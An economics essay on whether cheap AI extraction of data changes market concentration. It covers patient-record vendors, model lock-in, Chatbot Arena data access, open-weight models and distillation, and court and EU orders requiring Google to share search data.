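Hospitals and the makers of their software can also enter the market. A group of US hospital systems set up and partly own Truveta, which pools their patients' records for research and has trained its own language model to turn notes into structured data. Epic, whose software many large US hospitals use for patient records, runs a research database called Cosmos with records from its customers. Both compete with data vendors, which would have to ask for access to these records.

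Flatiron can use clinics' records only while the clinics keep using OncoEMR and renew their agreements. Clinics can now run an open-weight model on their own computers to extract data from their records, so they may ask for a larger share of the revenue or sell their data elsewhere. Roche does not publish Flatiron's prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has begun.

The market for patient records supports the second position most clearly, though hospitals and software makers may gain more than the firms that now sell the data. That position would be weaker if a newcomer without its own clinics, tests or record software built a dataset that drug companies accepted in place of Flatiron's. A newcomer might do this by asking patients for their records, since patients in the United States have a legal right to copies and can share them. A model could read even badly organised copies cheaply,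 but the company would still have to persuade each patient to share them, and those who agreed might be younger or healthier than the rest.

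## What this means for the concentration of AI capability

Cheap extraction may let dozens of firms sell data from company accounts or court records, but many of them will use models from a few AI developers. Concentration can therefore fall in a specialised market, such as legal research, while it rises among the developers of general models.

### Many data vendors, few model developers

Suppose three vendors sell data from company accounts, and each employs analysts to extract it. Cheap extraction by language models then brings in 27 more vendors, and all 30 use models from the same three developers, with ten vendors relying on each. The market for the data is now much less concentrated. But a fault in one developer's model could put the same error into ten vendors' records, and a change in its terms would affect all ten. Vendors that relied on analysts did not depend on a few suppliers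 in this way, because they hired from a labour market that no firm controlled.

The market for patient data can be concentrated even when the model market is competitive, for example if many developers offer models that read medical notes well but one company holds the notes.

Developers earn little from selling extraction. At Scout's price, 30 vendors that each extracted 13 fields from a million documents would spend about $1.8 million in total. Open-weight models do much of the same work and keep the price down. Extraction is more likely to strengthen the leading developers indirectly, by bringing them customers, knowledge of how those customers work and a way into their markets.

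### How model developers could gain ground

Developers have large fixed costs and can serve each extra customer cheaply. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, adds that AI systems often improve with use, and that the combination can give the leading firms increasing returns. The computing used to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost an estimated $192 million, which is $192 per customer with a million customers and $1.92 with 100 million.

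By Sutton's reasoning, such costs leave a market with a few large firms when customers respond strongly to quality. That condition fits AI agents that do a day's work unsupervised, but not simple extraction, where a better model adds nothing once the extracted figure is correct.

A developer that sells to many data vendors could also learn from which documents they process, which fields they want and which answers they correct. But contracts with business customers usually forbid training on this material, so the leading developers may learn more from consumers and their own applications than from data vendors.

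Corrections can be valuable when a company is allowed to use them. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used corrections from programmers at Tencent Cloud, whose software suggests code as they type. The system recorded the code that a programmer finally left where the model had made a suggestion. Another model cut this down to the part that would have been a useful suggestion at the time, and the team trained the first model to produce it. Programmers accepted 25.7 per cent of suggestions before the training and 35.7 per cent afterwards. Results kept improving as the team added data, with no sign of levelling off.

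When an analyst corrects a pension charge that a model extracted, the correction can also help train the model, but the company that runs the application collects it. Tencent ran both the application and the model, whereas a start-up that builds on another company's model may keep the corrections to itself. Model developers therefore have a reason to launch their own applications, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing in law.

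Developers can also pay for exclusive licences, and a leader can often outbid a challenger. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year from doctors. A rival could enter the market only with a licence to certain journals, and each firm would then earn $40 million. The rival would pay up to $40 million a year for the licence, but the leader would pay up to $60 million to keep it from the rival. Economists have made the same argument about patents, which a dominant firm may buy only to stop others from using them. The argument depends on the two firms competing for the same customers. If they served different customers, the publisher would earn more by licensing to both. Reddit, for example, sold access to both Google and OpenAI.

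### Lock-in to one model

A developer can keep a customer even without learning anything from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which the quality of the general AI model stays fixed, while the company that builds on it, the deployer, learns to adapt it more cheaply. In the second period, a rival AI model appears and the deployer chooses between the two.

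Suppose a legal start-up spends $100,000 adapting one developer's model to its work. Its engineers now know how the model behaves, so adapting the next version will cost only $20,000. Moving to a rival's model would cost $70,000, because some of the tools and instructions the first developer has published also work with the rival's model. The first developer can therefore charge up to $50,000 more than the rival and keep the customer. If it published all its tools and instructions, the move might cost $30,000, and the premium would shrink to $10,000.

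Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns:

- If learning is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave later.
- If learning is stronger, it still charges a high fee but publishes less, so that leaving costs more.
- If learning is very strong, it charges a low fee to encourage use and can publish more again, because the deployer's experience is enough to keep it.

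A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that had kept its fee low to win long-term customers might give up on keeping them and raise the fee. The higher fee could discourage deployers from adapting the model at all, and in some cases society would lose more from this than it gained from easier switching.

The problem can disappear if deployers can take their experience from one model to another. They mostly can in extraction, since a list of fields, an answer key and the programs that check totals work with any model. A firm that has built an extraction system can test a new model against its answer key in an afternoon. Instructions for long-running agents are probably harder to move, because they depend more on how a particular model behaves.

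Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that merges with a deployer. Customers gain if learning is strong, because the deployer no longer pays the developer a fee and the merged firm adapts the model more. They can lose if learning is weak, because the merged firm may pass up a rival model that is cheaper to adapt.

### Unequal access to test data

Developers also learn from public tests such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use the ranking in their marketing and can learn from the questions and votes their models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the data, Google 19.2 per cent, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7 per cent.

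Chatbot Arena showed some companies' models to users far more often than others. It also let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Testing that many versions raises the best score by chance alone. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

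Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They interpret this as fitting the model to the test rather than making it better in general. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models did less well on Arena, and Arena's organisers may have changed their practices since. But the result is still relevant to specialised markets. A data vendor wants a model that fits its own customers' questions, so feedback on those questions could be very valuable to it even if it didn't improve the model's general ability.

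### Open-weight models and switching

Several developments work against concentration among AI developers. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of model ability. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* that running all of the index's tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Anthropic took first place with a newer model a few days later.

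Customers do switch models. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which programmers can send requests to many companies' models, so switching takes little effort. Taboga estimates that the share of its traffic handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 per cent in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026. Traffic to these models still grew almost 40-fold, because OpenRouter's total traffic rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week. These figures exaggerate the shift in the whole market, because customers who care most about price are the most likely to use such a marketplace, while many large companies buy directly from a developer.

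Other customers pay more to stay with closed models. In mid-2025, according to a study that Taboga cites, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86. Open models performed about 90 per cent as well, yet closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic. Banks and hospitals may want a supplier that is contractually responsible for failures, and downloading a model does not give them one. Some customers also avoid Chinese suppliers, and Australia has banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems.

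Open-weight models may also help large companies more than small ones. In the three days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 per cent, while shares in Alibaba, which also develops models, fell by less than 1 per cent. Alibaba also earns money from cloud computing and online shops, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax depend mainly on their models. Other news moved markets that week, so the release may not explain all of the difference, but the difference is consistent with cheaper models helping companies that sell complementary products or services.

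The supply of new open models depends on companies choosing to release their weights, and they can stop. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. If Chinese companies also stopped, data vendors could keep using the models already released for extraction but would fall behind on harder work.

### What distillation can copy

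Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes usage data less of a private advantage. What a developer learned from millions of corrections shows in its model's answers, which a rival can collect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3.

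Taboga gives two reasons to think that distillation has limits. One is that copied behaviour breaks down over long tasks. If the copy departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If the copy has a 1 per cent chance (ε) of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the chance that it departs at least once is about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over 100. After a departure, the copy faces situations that its examples did not cover. The original learned to recover from its own mistakes by trial and error, but the copy's examples show only successes. Reading one field from a filing takes very few steps, so distillation should work well for extraction and less well for an agent that researches a company for several hours.

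The formula gives the chance of leaving the path, not of failing, since some departures are harmless. Copiers can also reduce the problem by letting the copy act and then querying the original for the action it would have taken in the situations the copy reached. Taboga cites the 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell that proposes this method. It takes many more queries, which makes the copier easier to detect.

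Developers also limit extraction by hiding much of the most useful material. Models often reason at length before they answer, and companies can show only a summary of that reasoning or just the conclusion. They can also slow or cut off access for accounts that appear to be collecting answers in bulk. Taboga concludes that nobody yet knows how long usage data will protect its owners.

Distillation also copies skills better than records. A rival could use Claude's answers to train its own model to classify court rulings as well as Claude does, but those answers would not include an unpublished bond price or a patient's notes unless someone had given Claude that information. If distillation becomes easier, exclusive source documents will therefore be worth more relative to usage data.

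### Orders to share search data

Regulators have acted on Google's records of searches and clicks, a large store of usage data. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 require Google to give "qualified competitors" certain data from its index of web pages and its records of users' behaviour, but no advertising data. The remedies last six years, and Fortune (2025) reported that a technical committee would help enforce them. Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) lists AI companies such as OpenAI among the competitors that could benefit.

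Google appealed and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing during the appeal. According to MLex (2026), he refused in May because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. Google can ask again, and the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeal court to hear the case as soon as 9 December. The order is in force, but in late October Google was still arguing with the government about how to carry it out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute fears that the court narrowed the government's proposals so much that the data will be of little use.

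The European Union already required Google to share search data under its Digital Markets Act, and Google had offered a dataset since March 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains why it attracted little interest. The data were four and a half months old on average. Google also left out any search that fewer than 30 signed-in users had made in the previous 13 months, which removed more than 90 per cent of distinct searches. In the Cliqz experiment, more data helped most with rare searches, so Google's dataset lacked the part a smaller search engine needed.

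On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set binding rules for the dataset. Google must share much more of the data it uses itself, after removing details that could identify users, and may delay it by only about a week unless a longer delay is technically unavoidable. The price must reflect the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. Sharing must begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google has challenged the order in court, arguing that it does not protect users' privacy well enough (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), and has asked the court to suspend it.

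Companies whose AI chatbots search the web can apply for the data, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page states that recipients may not use it to train general-purpose models. OpenAI could use it to find better pages for ChatGPT to read, but not to train its next model. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered its service there for two years or, if it is newer, have received more than €50 million of investment. These requirements would exclude most start-ups.

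Neither order covers specialised databases, so a legal start-up has no right to Westlaw's records of what lawyers search for. Sharing data may not change much in search either, since Google's market share stayed the same when Allcott and colleagues simulated giving its data to Bing.

### How a sharing rule can soften competition

Compulsory data sharing can hurt customers before any data is shared, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to sell below cost now, as Hagiu and Wright found.

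An invented example, loosely based on their model, shows the size of the effect. An incumbent's product is worth $10 a year to each customer, net of the cost of serving them. An entrant's is worth $5 but would be worth $10.50 after one year of customer data. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Without a sharing rule, the entrant knows that winning the customers for one year would let it earn 50 cents from each of them every year afterwards, which is worth $4.50 today. So it will sell for as much as $4.50 below cost, an offer worth $9.50 to a customer. The incumbent matches that offer by charging 50 cents above cost, and keeps the market every year.

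Suppose a regulator announces that the entrant will receive the data at the start of the third year. In the second year, the entrant gains nothing by winning customers early, so its best offer is worth $5 and the incumbent can charge $5 above cost. In the first year, winning customers would bring the entrant's profit forward by only one year, so its best offer is worth $5.45.

| Sharing rule | Customer's gain, year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year |
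|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.50 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Data arrive in year 3 | $5.45 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Data arrive immediately | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The delayed rule costs each customer about $4 in today's money, while immediate sharing helps customers. The result also depends on how hard the entrant was competing before the rule. If customer data would raise the value of the entrant's product only to $10.10, the entrant would never have sold far below cost, and customers would have gained just $5.90 a year without a rule. The delayed rule would then leave each customer about $32 better off.

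The US order resembles the delayed rule, because more than a year after Mehta's decision the two sides were still disputing the details. But AI companies still compete for users, and many offer free assistants that search the web. They want those users for subscriptions and advertising as well as for data. The European ban on training general models also preserves an incentive to compete, because a developer that wants users' conversations for training still has to attract them. The five-year limit helps preserve that incentive too.

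Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about privacy rules. If a rule stops every firm from learning from its customers, a leader that has already learned what it needs loses little, while a newcomer loses its means of catching up. Clauses that forbid AI companies to train on business data could have the same effect, although they also prevent the leaders from extending their lead.

### Data or computing power

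Spending is a rough measure of what AI developers think they lack. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Google reportedly paid $60 million a year to license Reddit's posts, about as much as Nvidia took in every two hours. Not all of Nvidia's customers develop models, and developers get much of their data for free or from their own users. Still, if data were the scarcer input, its owners should be able to charge far more. If licence fees rose to, say, a tenth of what developers spend on computing, that would be a strong sign that control of data had begun to matter more.

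Moonshot's record also suggests that computing power matters. Days after releasing Kimi K3, it paused new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. With about $300 million in yearly revenue in June 2026, it probably had far fewer users to learn from than OpenAI, but it still came close to the leading models. If Moonshot relied on distillation, its success would be better evidence that the value of usage data is hard to keep private than that usage data has little value.

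A direct test would be to train the same model several times, first with more computing power and the same data, then with more user corrections and the same computing power. If doubling the corrections improved the model more than an equally expensive increase in computing power, then data would be limiting the model more than computing power. Dong and colleagues varied only the amount of data, and only for one task. The large developers can run the full comparison but have little reason to publish it.

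The European order could begin to provide outside evidence in 2027. If search engines and chatbots that receive Google's data quickly match its results on rare searches, lack of data was holding them back. If they improve only slightly, their models, computing capacity or web index are more likely to be holding them back. In specialised markets, the equivalent test is whether a developer with an exclusive archive of judgments or patient notes keeps its lead in that field after a rival releases a stronger general model.
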